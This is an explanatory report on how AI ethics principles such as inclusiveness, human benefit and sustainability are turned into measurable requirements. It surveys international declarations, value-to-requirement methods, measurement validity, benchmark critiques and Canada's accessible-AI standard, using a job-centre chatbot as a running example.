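# Turning inclusiveness, human benefit and sustainability into measurable requirements for AI

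## What do the principles say, and who has adopted them?

Since 2017, governments, companies, research institutes and professional bodies have published principles for artificial intelligence (AI), which are general statements of what it should be or do. Common principles are that AI should include everyone, serve the good of humankind and be sustainable, meaning that it meets present needs without preventing future generations from meeting theirs. Organizations can easily sign up to such principles, but it is hard to check whether AI meets them. Someone who has read that AI should benefit all people still does not know what to look for in a hospital's software, or in a country's AI industry, to tell whether it does.

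Turning a principle into something that can be checked takes a criterion, a requirement, an indicator and a threshold. Suppose a city runs a telephone health line, and software transcribes what callers say so that a nurse can act on it. The principle is inclusiveness, which means that people of every group can use AI, benefit from it and help shape it. A criterion is one aspect of the principle on which a system can do better or worse, such as how accurately the software transcribes different accents. A requirement is a checkable statement of what the city must do, in this case ensure that the software accurately transcribes callers from each of the city's language communities. An indicator is the observable evidence, such as the share of words the software gets wrong in each community. The threshold is the value at which the city meets the requirement, say no more than 8 wrong words in 100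 for any community (an invented figure).

To operationalise a principle is to state what one would observe if the principle were met, and how one would observe it. In the health line example, one average for the whole city could hide a community for which the line barely works, so the example needs disaggregated results, meaning a separate result for each group. Word errors are also only an indirect measure, because the city wants callers to end up healthier and a transcript does not show well-being (how well a person's life goes for that person). Researchers call a quality that must be inferred a construct, and the degree to which an indicator measures its construct is the indicator's validity. A low error rate also provides no evidence about people who never call.

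### From "beneficial AI" to intergovernmental texts

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) is one of the earliest sets of principles. It came out of Beneficial AI 2017, a conference at Asilomar in California organised by the institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. The first of the 23 principles makes the goal of research "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". The principles differ on who should benefit. Under Principle 14, AI should benefit "as many people as possible", which a developer could satisfy while leaving out the people who are hardest to reach. Under Principle 15, the prosperity that AI creates should benefit "all of humanity". Principle 23 applies only to superintelligence, AI far beyond human abilities, which should serve all humanity "rather than one state or organization". None of the 23 mentions the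 environment. The 5,720 signatories are individuals, many of them AI researchers, and their signatures commit no government.

Governments followed in May 2019, when the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted what it describes as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Forty-two countries adopted the principles initially, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). By 2024 the number was above 47, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Examples of international principles*, a side-by-side list by an Australian state body. The same list shows that the OECD's wording has spread: Brazil's national AI strategy repeats the OECD headings almost word for word, and Singapore's testing framework for AI has an item on "inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being". The G20 countries also welcomed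 a set of principles drawn from the OECD text in June 2019. The most widely adopted text is the Recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. UNESCO reports that its 193 member states adopted it by acclamation in November 2021.

Three other much-cited texts have narrower backing. An expert group presented the EU's guidelines, with their seven "requirements", in April 2019, after more than 500 comments on a draft. The Beijing AI Principles of May 2019 came from research institutes, Peking and Tsinghua universities and an industry league that includes Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019). They are not a central government document, as TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles a step in the right direction* (2019) pointed out, though people sometimes take them for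 Chinese state policy. China has a separate set of national governance principles. Australia's eight principles, from November 2019, are the government's own but voluntary, and in October 2025 the government moved on to simpler guidance with six practices.

The OECD and UNESCO texts are voluntary too. An OECD recommendation is a "political commitment" without legal force, and UNESCO's members apply its recommendation "on a voluntary basis".

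### One word, several demands

All five texts favour inclusiveness, but sometimes this means access and sometimes non-discrimination. In UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the member states want the benefits of AI to be "available and accessible to all", and the expert group's summary in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) calls for AI that is "accessible to all, regardless of any disability". The fairness principle in the Australian Government's *Australia’s AI Ethics Principles* (2019) covers both access and non-discrimination, stating that systems should be "inclusive and accessible" and should not result in "unfair discrimination".

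Some principles call for the gains from AI to be shared. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists "reducing economic, social, gender and other inequalities" among the outcomes to pursue, and its passage on work calls on governments to aim for benefits that are "broadly and fairly shared". The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), drafted by a group led by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, call for open platforms that prevent data monopolies and share benefits "to the greatest extent". Some principles also call for participation. UNESCO's members say the way to achieve inclusiveness is "active participation of all individuals or groups", the EU group wants developers to involve stakeholders throughout a system's life, and the Australian government wants developers to consult the people affected.

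In practice, a system can easily be inclusive in one of these four senses but not in another. The city could make its health line free for everyone and still transcribe one community's speech poorly. It could fix the transcription and keep all the savings, or share the savings without asking any callers how the line should work. An auditor who calls the line "inclusive" tells the public very little without specifying which of the four they tested.

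A single principle can contain conflicting aims. The Beijing principles call for AI to benefit "as many people as possible", and above all the people whom developers tend to overlook. If a developer can add either a million users in a well-served city or ten thousand in a neglected region, the first aim favours the city and the second favours the region, and there is no rule for trading them off. The preamble to UNESCO's text includes respect for people who do not want to take part in every technological development, so low use of AI in a community is not automatically a failure of inclusion. Anyone who uses adoption rates as an indicator has to account for this.

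The principles differ less on human good, but the differences matter for measurement. For the EU group, AI systems "should benefit all human beings, including future generations". The Australian government uses nearly the same phrase but puts "ideally" in front of it, which makes it a hope rather than a requirement. The standard in the Beijing principles is "the overall interests of mankind", a total that could rise while some people lose, although the same principle also protects individual rights and dignity. UNESCO's members want AI to enhance people's quality of life, but they let individuals or groups define that term, provided the definition violates nobody's rights. That is a reasonable position for 193 countries to take, but it means that no single indicator of quality of life can follow from the text. The OECD's *Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being*, which explains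 the principle of that name, promises prosperity for "individuals, society, and planet", but it is unclear what one would measure to tell whether a planet is prosperous.

Sustainability has the widest range of meanings. UNESCO's members treat it as "constantly evolving goals" across human, social, cultural, economic and environmental dimensions, and ask for continuous assessment of all of them. They also want everyone involved in AI to reduce its carbon footprint. The OECD's principle originally referred to sustainable development, and governments added an explicit reference to environmental sustainability only in the 2024 revision, because its importance had "grown considerably". The OECD wording covers outcomes that people should pursue with AI, such as protecting natural environments, while UNESCO's carbon clause covers the damage done by AI itself. A coal-powered data centre that runs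 climate models could do well by the OECD wording and badly by UNESCO's carbon clause.

These texts stay near the start of the steps from principle to threshold. The EU group's seven "requirements" are mostly principles or criteria in the sense used here, since nobody could check "benefit all human beings" as it stands. The group recognised this and attached an assessment list, which organisations tried out in the second half of 2019, and it published a revised self-assessment checklist in July 2020. OECD governments agreed to encourage "internationally comparable indicators" of AI research, development and deployment, and to gather evidence of progress on the principles, but they did not supply any indicators. The Beijing drafters likewise called for more detailed guidelines for particular fields. In 2019 TechNode complained that the world already had enough "fluffy, feel-good utterances"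 and needed concrete examples, a criticism that applied to AI principles in general.

### Paris and New Delhi

The next texts came from a series of international AI summits. The AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 produced the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The signatories' priorities included narrowing digital divides, avoiding market concentration and "making AI sustainable for people and the planet". The statement sets no thresholds, but some of its initiatives would at least produce data. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy impact with the International Energy Agency and planned a network of observatories on AI and jobs. Nine countries also launched a platform to support AI in the public interest.

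Fifty-seven states, including China, signed the Paris AI summit declaration (the published list has 58 entries because Estonia appears twice), along with the European Commission, the African Union Commission and a number of other organisations. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. US Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry and said that AI must stay free of "ideological bias" (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). A spokesman for the British prime minister said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security.

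A year later both governments endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi, dated 19 February 2026. Reports differ on the number of endorsers. The Indian foreign ministry lists 92: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The list includes the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia. Fifty states appear on both this list and the Paris one, but seven that signed in Paris, including Nigeria and South Africa, are missing from the New Delhi list.

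According to the preamble, AI's promise is best realised "only when its benefits are shared by humanity". The rest of the declaration consists of seven pillars, each with one or more instruments.

| Pillar | What the endorsers support | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Affordable connectivity and access to AI resources for all countries | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, "voluntary and non-binding" |
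| Economic growth and social good | Wide adoption, open-source and other accessible AI | Global AI Impact Commons, a "voluntary initiative" for copying successful uses |
| Secure and trusted AI | Security, industry-led voluntary measures, "appropriate policy frameworks" | Trusted AI Commons, a "voluntary and non-binding" collection of tools and benchmarks, with a voluntary guidance note |
| Science | Fewer barriers to research infrastructure | International Network of AI for Science Institutions, "voluntary and collaborative" |
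| Access for social empowerment | Access to knowledge, services and opportunities for "all sections of society" | An unnamed "voluntary and collaborative platform" for exchanging practices |
| Human capital | AI literacy, training of workers and public officials | Voluntary guiding principles for reskilling, and a playbook on workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Energy-efficient and affordable systems | Voluntary guiding principles on efficient AI, and a playbook on infrastructure |

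Endorsers only "take note" of most of these instruments. The instruments set no indicators, targets or dates. The first pillar is the closest to inclusiveness as access. To show it had done its part, a country would need to know what counts as affordable, for which resources, and by when, but the declaration specifies none of this. The Trusted AI Commons includes benchmarks, but countries and companies can adapt or ignore them.

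Neither text proves why the United States and the United Kingdom signed the New Delhi declaration, so their reasons can only be inferred. Vance objected to regulation in Paris, and the New Delhi declaration involves none. It also omits the terms "inclusive", "sustainable" and "human rights", all of which appear in the Paris statement, and reduces concern for the planet to energy efficiency and a mention of natural resources. The hosts appear to have gained signatures by asking for less, although many other factors affect summit diplomacy.

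### The UN dialogue of July 2026

The most recent UN step is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its mandate ties AI to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and to closing digital divides "between and within countries" (quoted in Digital Watch, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*). By the UN's count, 163 countries sent delegations. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US took part at working level and stressed adoption and economic growth.

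The two chairs' summary of where they saw agreement at the Dialogue goes further than New Delhi on inclusiveness. The excerpt in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets the condition that countries build "capacity, not access alone", which means the computing power, skills and institutions to develop and govern AI as well as use it. Counting users would not measure this, since a country could have millions of chatbot users and no such capacity. Support for the idea was uneven. Tanner and colleagues note that in the consultations before the meeting, which drew over 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

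Participants also called for a shift from "abstract ethics to concrete implementation", in the words of Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and "measurable progress" in its *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, came closest to a measurable requirement when he proposed in an opening speech that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030. His proposal has an indicator (the share of renewable energy), a threshold (100%) and a date.

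## How does a principle become a requirement that can be checked?

Most AI principles are much less definite than Guterres's proposal for data centres, so philosophers, engineers and standards bodies have developed methods for turning them into something auditors can check. Depending on the method, the result is a specification for engineers, a grade, a list of answered questions or a file of documented decisions. Every method requires people to make choices that the principle does not settle, so two careful teams could start from the same principle and write different requirements, one that a system passes and one that it fails.

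### Values, norms and design requirements

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology, proposed one of the simplest schemes in *Translating Values into Design Requirements* (2013). He arranges the aims of a design in three layers. Values such as safety or sustainability are at the top and serve as the principles. Norms are in the middle and tell designers what to do or avoid. Design requirements are at the bottom and describe the product itself. One of his examples is chicken farming, which Delft Design for Values (2018) mentions in its account of a lecture. The value is animal welfare, a norm is that hens should have enough living space, and a design requirement is a minimum floor area for each hen.

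In slides for KNVI, the Dutch association of information professionals, van de Poel distinguishes conceptualisation, which clarifies what a value means in general, from specification, which makes it definite enough to guide decisions in one context. A philosopher can conceptualise sustainability as justice between generations without knowing any engineering, but specifying it for a data centre takes knowledge of power, water and hardware. Van de Poel also says that a good norm must be an appropriate response to the value, and that following it must be enough to do the value justice. A norm about living space for hens is an appropriate response to animal welfare, but following it is not enough, since a hen with plenty of room can still be ill. Designers therefore usually need several norms for one value.

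A critic can also read the hierarchy upwards and ask what a given requirement is for, since each requirement serves a norm and each norm serves a value. An example from IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European project on farming technology, shows why this is useful. The value is the user's autonomy, a norm is to refrain from steering users' decisions, and one requirement is to always reveal the available options. An app could list every option and still put the supplier's favourite at the top, where most farmers would choose it. It would meet the requirement but break the norm. This can happen because the relationship between the layers is, as the guide describes it, "not deductive".

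Suppose a public job centre introduces a chatbot to advise people on benefits, training and vacancies, and its managers promise that it will be "inclusive". The table shows the steps from that promise to a threshold, with another defensible choice at each step. All the figures are invented.

| Step | The team's choice | A reasonable alternative | What the alternative would change |
|---|---|---|---|
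| Value | Inclusiveness as access: everyone entitled to advice can get it | Inclusiveness as participation: job seekers help decide what the chatbot does | Auditors would examine meetings and decisions instead of answers |
| Norm | People who speak the official language poorly should get advice as good as fluent speakers get | Nobody should get worse advice than the centre's staff gave before | The chatbot could pass while the gap between groups stayed as wide as ever |
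| Requirement | The chatbot answers correctly in the centre's six most common languages | An adviser phones anyone the chatbot cannot help within one working day | The centre would pay for staff instead of translation, and speakers of a seventh language would gain |
| Indicator | Share of 200 test questions in each language that the chatbot answers correctly, as judged by advisers | Share of users in each language who file a valid benefit claim within two weeks | The result would reflect real use, but also how hard the forms are |
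| Threshold | At least 90% in every language | At least 90% on average | Good results in five languages could hide a bad one in the sixth |

If the chatbot scores 96, 95, 94, 93, 92 and 76% in the six languages, its average is 91%. It passes on the average but fails on the team's own threshold. Further testing would not show which threshold is right, because that depends on how much the centre owes to the speakers of the sixth language.

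The centre also has to decide how to allow for chance in the test scores. With 200 questions, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. A chatbot that would get 87% right over a very large number of questions would still reach 90% on the test about one time in eight. The centre could use more questions, or it could require the lower end of the margin to be above 90%. The stricter rule would sometimes fail a chatbot that is good enough, so the centre has to decide whether that is worse than passing one that isn't.

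Either every interest group or a smaller group could make these choices. The Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* describes a session that applied van de Poel's scheme to Tada, the city's values for digital projects, which include "inclusive" and "control". Inviting every interest group follows naturally from those two values, but it takes a lot of work. The board's alternative is a smaller group that keeps a proper record of its reasoning, and one participant proposed an online document that would be kept up to date. For the job centre, a public record would at least let speakers of the seventh language see who left them out and why. However, letting a small group decide what "inclusive" means already rules out one meaning of the word, that every interest group takes part in the decision.

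### Grades in place of a pass mark

The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) offers a way to score how well an AI system upholds a value. The group, led by the German engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung foundation, calls its model VCIO, for values, criteria, indicators and observables. Criteria define when a system fulfils or violates a value. Indicators are signs of whether the system meets a criterion, written as questions. Observables are the possible answers, ranked from best to worst.

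The group uses a lake as an example. People who drink from it and people who fish in it both want good water quality, but less phosphate makes better drinking water and supports fewer fish, so their criteria give opposite judgments of the same phosphate reading. The group concludes that people have to argue for criteria and indicators, just as they argue for values, because nobody can derive them by logic.

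In its worked example, the group places inclusion under justice. One indicator is who has access to the application. The best answer is "unrestricted access", followed by restrictions that correlate with traits such as gender or race, and the worst is restrictions based directly on those traits. Another indicator is whether affected groups have a way to take part, and its answers, from best to worst, are "on a regular basis", "only once" and "no". The job centre's chatbot would get the best answer on access once it was open to everyone on the web, even if it was useless in the sixth language. It could get the best answer on participation if the centre held regular meetings but ignored what people said at them. The group calls these lists a "work-in-progress".

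One of the top answers is also unattainable for most useful systems. For the indicator on analysing training data, the best answer is that "demographic parity, equality of odds and opportunities are ensured". Suppose the job centre also had software that predicted who would find work within three months. Demographic parity means that the same share of each group gets a positive prediction. Equality of odds means that the share with a positive prediction is the same in every group among people who find work (call this share t), and also among people who do not (call it f). If a proportion p of a group finds work, the share of that group with a positive prediction is tp + f(1 − p), or f + (t − f)p. When p differs between groups, this share can be equal only if t = f, which means that people who will find work are no more or less likely to get a positive prediction than people who will not.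 So a prediction that carries any information cannot satisfy both conditions when the groups' real outcomes differ.

That matters because of how the group combines answers. It proposes a label like the one for energy efficiency, with a grade from A to G for each of six values: transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability. The grade could be an average, as in schools, where a D and a B make a C, or it could depend on minimum requirements, as in water testing, where a bad phosphate level lowers the rating whatever the salt level is. The group recommends minimum requirements because it considers every indicator necessary. For example, checking for bias is useless if the team then does nothing about it. But if an A for justice required the best answer on every indicator, no informative predictor could earn one where outcomes differ between groups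 of people. The group itself points out another drawback, that a supplier with a B overall has little reason to improve any single indicator, and suggests adding a "+" to reward those who do.

The grade describes the system but does not determine whether it is good enough for a given use. The group borrows a risk matrix to judge this. Its two axes are the intensity of the potential harm and how much people depend on the decision. The matrix has five classes, from class 0, which needs no rating, to class 4, in which nobody may use AI. A regulator could, for example, require at least a B on every value in class 2. A job seeker who needs benefits cannot switch to a rival job centre, so the chatbot would probably need better grades at the job centre than on a commercial jobs site.

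### Checklists, and what they leave open

The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI), the EU expert group's self-assessment checklist, splits each of the group's seven "requirements" into elements and each element into questions. Transparency, for instance, consists of traceability, explainability and open communication about a system's limits. One traceability question is whether the organisation has measures to continuously assess the quality of the input data. Another part of the list covers whether the team assessed how usable the interface is for people who have disabilities or are at risk of exclusion.

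An organisation that works through ALTAI produces a set of answers about itself, but someone has to judge what counts as a "yes". Bayerl, Lawlor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Operational ethics guidelines on use cases related to human behaviour and cognition* that practitioners still have to work out what the measures should look like, which ones are sufficient and how to tell whether they succeed. The job centre could truthfully answer that it had assessed its chatbot's interface for people at risk of exclusion, even if the assessment had found that many of them could not use it.

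Bayerl and colleagues offer guidelines for turning principles into requirements that can be checked. The guidelines come from AIOLIA, an EU-funded project that paired academics with companies and other organisations in six European use cases. These included doctors reading scans, engineers checking car software, personnel staff assessing who is likely to fall for phishing emails, and therapists using deepfakes to treat grief. By June 2025 the project's members had picked the principles that mattered most in each case, though the principles for two cases were later revised. Between July 2025 and January 2026 the partners broke the principles into components, listed measures for each component and reviewed the results. They ended up with 12 principles, 37 components and 175 measures, of which 101 were technical (such as logs or tests for bias) and 74 organisational (such as training or review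 boards). Bayerl and colleagues then condensed the procedure into four steps: identify the principles, identify their components, create measures, and validate the result with the people involved.

The paper's most interesting finding is that the principles overlapped. Transparency was a principle in some use cases and a component of fairness or privacy in others. Auditability was a component of accountability in one case and of transparency in another. The paper concludes that a "tidy principle-based framework is an illusion". The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because the summary table seems to contain a copying error that inflates the overlap. It lists validity, bias and privacy as the components of human oversight, but an earlier table lists those three under non-maleficence in the medical case, and the engineers' actual components for human oversight were different. The transparency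 and auditability examples are unaffected, though, and they are enough to make it hard to score each principle separately, because the same log file could raise the score for three of them.

The guidelines give organisations measures to choose from, but few ways to tell when they have done enough. The suggested checks include the rate of complaints and the time it takes to sort incidents, but each organisation sets its own targets. The guidelines acknowledge that carrying out every measure does not mean "ethics is solved". Validation meetings covered only four of the six use cases. In the phishing case, data scientists tended to favour technical measures and lawyers governance measures. The choice of participants would affect the list of measures in almost any such exercise. The guidelines recommend including end-users from the start, as well as people who do not use the system but are affected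 by it. At the job centre, that would include people who gave up on the chatbot after one try.

### Procedures for making the choices

Some methods set out a process for choosing values and requirements without specifying what those should be. In 2021 the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, published IEEE 7000, a standard process for addressing ethical concerns during system design. The design team first describes how the system will operate and whom it will affect. It then works with stakeholders to identify the values at stake, considering the benefits and harms the system may cause, its effects on people's character, and the duties people owe one another. The team ranks the values and records them in a register. It derives "ethical value requirements", which can be organisational or technical, from each important value. It then translates these into system requirements, putting in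 more effort where the ethical risk is greater.

At the job centre, a team considering benefits and harms might identify wrong advice that costs someone a month's income. Considering duties, it might identify a claimant's right to talk to a human being, which a test of correct answers would never detect. The main product of IEEE 7000 is a trail that an auditor can follow from a line in the specification back to a value and the people who raised it. The team uses its own judgement to decide which stakeholders to invite and how to rank the values. The standard sets no thresholds, so two job centres could both conform to it, one with a threshold of 90% and the other with 60%.

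Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024), in *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices*, are more concerned with who interprets the principles. They write about military AI but intend their method for other high-risk fields too, such as healthcare and the courts. Staff left to interpret their institution's principles may pick the most convenient reading, or may lack the time and expertise to choose well. Taddeo et al. therefore propose an independent board of experts and representatives of the people affected, whose members argue towards norms that all of them could accept as fair.

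The board first divides a system's life into stages (procurement, design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement) and notes who is accountable and what could go wrong at each. This takes judgement, because a risk that falls between two stages may go unnoticed. The board then interprets each principle by its purpose, as courts often do with constitutions and treaties, and writes requirements that a project must meet before it moves to the next stage. Finally, it balances conflicting principles by setting how strictly a project must meet each requirement in a given use. For example, a supplier's secrecy about its software might be tolerable for a logistics system but much less so for a weapon.

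Taddeo and colleagues use the UK Ministry of Defence's principle of "human-centricity" as an example. They take its purpose to be respect for the environment and for the people an AI system may affect, balanced against military necessity. For the procurement stage, they derive four requirements: an analysis of ethical risks with a plan to reduce them, a cost-benefit analysis showing that any breaches of rights are proportionate, evidence that the solution is more sustainable than the alternatives, and evidence that the supplier is transparent. These requirements are much more definite than the principle, but some of their terms still need their own indicators. For example, whether a system is "more sustainable" depends on which alternatives the buyer compares it with and whether the comparison covers energy, materials or both. Taddeo and colleagues leave verification to each organisation's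 internal policies. Their example is also hypothetical, because no board of this kind had met, and Taddeo sits on the ministry's ethics advisory board. There is therefore no evidence yet that independence, the method's main safeguard, works in practice.

### Why well-being is harder to check than reliability

These methods work better for some principles than for others. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AI and Ethics*, examined as software engineers how a team could show that it had met each of Australia's eight AI principles. They treat fairness, privacy and security, and reliability and safety as software qualities, for which engineers already have methods. Developers can validate reliability in numbers, and for privacy they can use tested design patterns and, in some cases, mathematical guarantees. But Zhu and colleagues find it "hard to justify" whether a system adequately fulfils the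 principles on well-being and human-centred values.

Reliability is easier to check than well-being or human-centred values. Australia defines reliability relative to a system's intended purpose, so a team can run the system and count the failures. Well-being is harder to assess because many things outside the system also affect it, and what benefits one person may harm another. The principle on human-centred values combines human rights, diversity and autonomy, which cannot be measured with a single number. Because AI systems solve problems with some independence, their designers also cannot list every goal and side effect in advance. They can test for the harms they anticipate, but the promise to benefit individuals, society and the environment also covers harms they did not anticipate.

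One research team reviewed its own project, software that predicts crop yields from satellite and farm data. To protect privacy, the team trained the model on each farm's own server and shared only encrypted updates. It checked fairness by looking for hidden variables that could skew predictions and by separating wheat from barley and one location from another. Its well-being requirements remained "high-level goals, not quantifiable metrics", and it did not consider well-being beyond the project. For human-centred values, it looked only at usability and accessibility. This is one project, assessed by the people who ran it, so it illustrates the pattern but doesn't show how common it is.

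Privacy requirements also leave some room for judgment. A farmer who left the project could have their data deleted, but the trained model would still reflect that data for a while. Even with a mathematical guarantee, someone has to decide how much leakage is acceptable. Still, engineers broadly agree on what a privacy failure looks like, whereas people disagree much more about what makes a life go well.

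When a principle is hard to quantify, Zhu and colleagues recommend relying more on evidence about process, such as whether developers consulted the people affected and how they settled trade-offs. This gives auditors something to check, but the AI Ethics Impact Group warns that judging by process alone invites "fig leaf behaviour", especially from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments. A record of twelve consultation meetings, for example, is weak evidence that anyone is better off.

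### Does the indicator measure the construct?

A requirement with a clear number may still measure the wrong thing. Social scientists have long had this problem with constructs such as intelligence, poverty and democracy, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach, 2021) applies their methods to AI. It argues that many harms attributed to biased algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and its measure. One of its examples is software that US hospitals used to select patients for extra care. The developers measured the construct, a patient's need for care, by what the patient's care was likely to cost. The software predicted costs well, but hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so it underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

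Jacobs and Wallach divide the question into reliability and validity. Reliability here means that repeated measurements of the same thing give similar results, which is different from the reliability of a machine. There are several kinds of validity, and no single test covers them all. The table applies them to the job centre. The construct is how well people in each language group can get usable advice, and the indicator is the share of the 200 test questions that the chatbot answers correctly.

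| Quality | What it means | A test at the job centre |
|---|---|---|
| Test–retest reliability | The same measurement gives a similar result next time | Ask the same questions a week later and compare the scores |
| Face validity | The measure looks plausible to people who know the subject | Show the questions and scores to advisers and job seekers |
| Content validity | The measure covers the important parts of the construct and leaves out irrelevant ones | Compare the 200 questions with a sample of real enquiries |
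| Convergent validity | The measure agrees with other sound measures of the same construct | Have bilingual advisers rate real conversations and compare their ratings with the scores |
| Discriminant validity | The measure does not pick up a different construct | Check whether advisers give higher marks to polished answers that are no more correct |
| Predictive validity | The measure predicts outcomes that should follow from the construct | See whether higher-scoring languages later have fewer rejected claims |
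| Hypothesis validity | The measure bears out what people already have good reason to expect | See whether scores are lower in languages with little text online for a model to learn from |
| Consequential validity | Using the measure has acceptable effects | Check whether developers tune the chatbot to the 200 questions and neglect the rest |

A measure can be very reliable and still invalid. If professional translators wrote the test questions in flawless, formal language, the chatbot might score 95% every week and still fail people who type in slang, with spelling mistakes, on an old phone. Repeating the measurement would not reveal this problem, but the content test would, because real enquiries would look very different from the test questions.

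Users' trust in the job centre's chatbot would be a poor measure of its success. Zhu and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, which is how a system actually behaves, from trust, which is a person's estimate of it and can be too high or too low. The farmers in the crop project found its privacy technology hard to understand, and trusted it largely because they trusted the team. Job centre users could likewise give high marks in a satisfaction survey to a friendly chatbot whose wrong advice nobody has discovered yet. Such a survey would fail the test of discriminant validity.

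Consequential validity is the most disputed item in the table. Some measurement theorists treat the effects of using a measure as a separate ethical matter, since a thermometer is no less accurate if someone misuses the reading. Jacobs and Wallach include these effects because a measure often changes the thing it measures. For example, if the centre closed its counter because the chatbot had passed the test, inclusion would get worse because the people the test missed would have nowhere left to go.

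Hanna Wallach and colleagues extended the approach to generative AI in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025), adapting a four-level framework from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. The top level is the background concept, all the meanings that people attach to a word like "inclusive". The second is the systematised concept, an explicit definition for the purpose at hand. The third is the measurement instruments, such as a set of questions with marking rules, and the fourth is the measurements themselves. Wallach and colleagues mainly object that AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to an instrument, without writing down what the instrument should measure.

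Writing the definition down helps people find out what they disagree about. Someone who says the chatbot is not inclusive because job seekers had no part in designing it disagrees with the centre's definition, and better test questions will not satisfy them. Others may accept the definition but criticise the instrument because its questions are out of date. Job seekers need no technical training to contribute fully to a debate about the definition. The levels resemble van de Poel's hierarchy but serve a different purpose. His conditions for a good norm are matters for argument, while most of the tests in the table produce evidence that could show the centre it was wrong.

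These tests take a lot of work, and a small public office might manage only three or four. Comparing the questions with real enquiries and following up on rejected claims would probably reveal the most, because both bring in facts from outside the test. Even good results on every test would not show that 90% was the right threshold, which depends on what the centre owes its users and what it can afford.

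### The validity of AI benchmarks

AI developers mostly compare their systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and reviewers have begun to hold these to the same standards. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues worked with 29 experts to review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16% used statistical methods to compare models. Such methods matter because benchmark scores have a margin of error, as in the job centre example. On 200 questions, a three-point gap between two models that both score around 90% could easily be due to chance.

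The reviewers also found failures of the kinds in the table. Some benchmarks have a problem with discriminant validity because they set a simple puzzle but require the answer in a complicated format, so a model that solves the puzzle but gets the format wrong looks worse at reasoning than it is. Others lead people to make claims that go far beyond the benchmark's content, such as taking a high score on medical exam questions as evidence that a model could do a doctor's work. These faults in how researchers design and interpret tests can make a model look better or worse than it is.

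Maria Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre reached similar conclusions in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), which draws on about 100 studies from the previous ten years. Recurring problems include poor documentation, test questions that leak into the data used to train models, and developers who tune their systems to the test. Eriksson and colleagues specifically looked for studies that discuss the shortcomings of benchmarks, so their review shows what can go wrong but not how often. The figures from Bean and colleagues are a better guide to frequency, although they cover only benchmarks from academic conferences and not the private tests that companies run on their own products.

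A job centre that chose its model by a published score for multilingual ability would inherit these weaknesses. It would still need its own 200 questions, because a general language benchmark is unlikely to test whether a model can explain to someone, in their own language, why the office has stopped their housing benefit.

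## How can one test whether a system works for everyone?

The job centre set a threshold of 90% in every language so that an average could not hide the people whom a system fails. Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), or CAN-ASC-6.2:2025, is a national standard that applies the same idea to disability. The federal agency announced it as a world first in *Canada releases world's first standard on accessible and equitable AI*. The committee that drafted the standard consisted mainly of people with disabilities and members of other groups that face discrimination. The standard is voluntary and the agency cannot enforce it, but auditors can assess whether an organisation conforms to it.

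### What the Canadian standard requires

Organisations must report disaggregated results for people with disabilities (clause 11.1.3). They must also tune their systems to be comparably accurate, reliable and robust for people with disabilities and for everyone else (11.1.2). They may not base a risk assessment solely on the risks and benefits to the majority, and must give priority to risks for people with disabilities (11.2.1). A city would therefore struggle to justify its health line by arguing that small gains for most callers outweigh a serious harm to a few.

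Clause 11.2.6 also bars organisations from subjecting people with disabilities to AI-assisted decisions without their informed consent and an equivalent alternative, such as a decision by a human being with relevant expertise. An organisation that replaces human decisions with AI must keep people who can still make them. An auditor could test much of this by comparing how long applicants wait for each kind of decision. However, the committee's definition requires "equivalent" timeliness, while its later clause on alternatives requires only "reasonable timeliness", so it is unclear whether a bank complies if its software decides in ten minutes and its loan officer takes three days.

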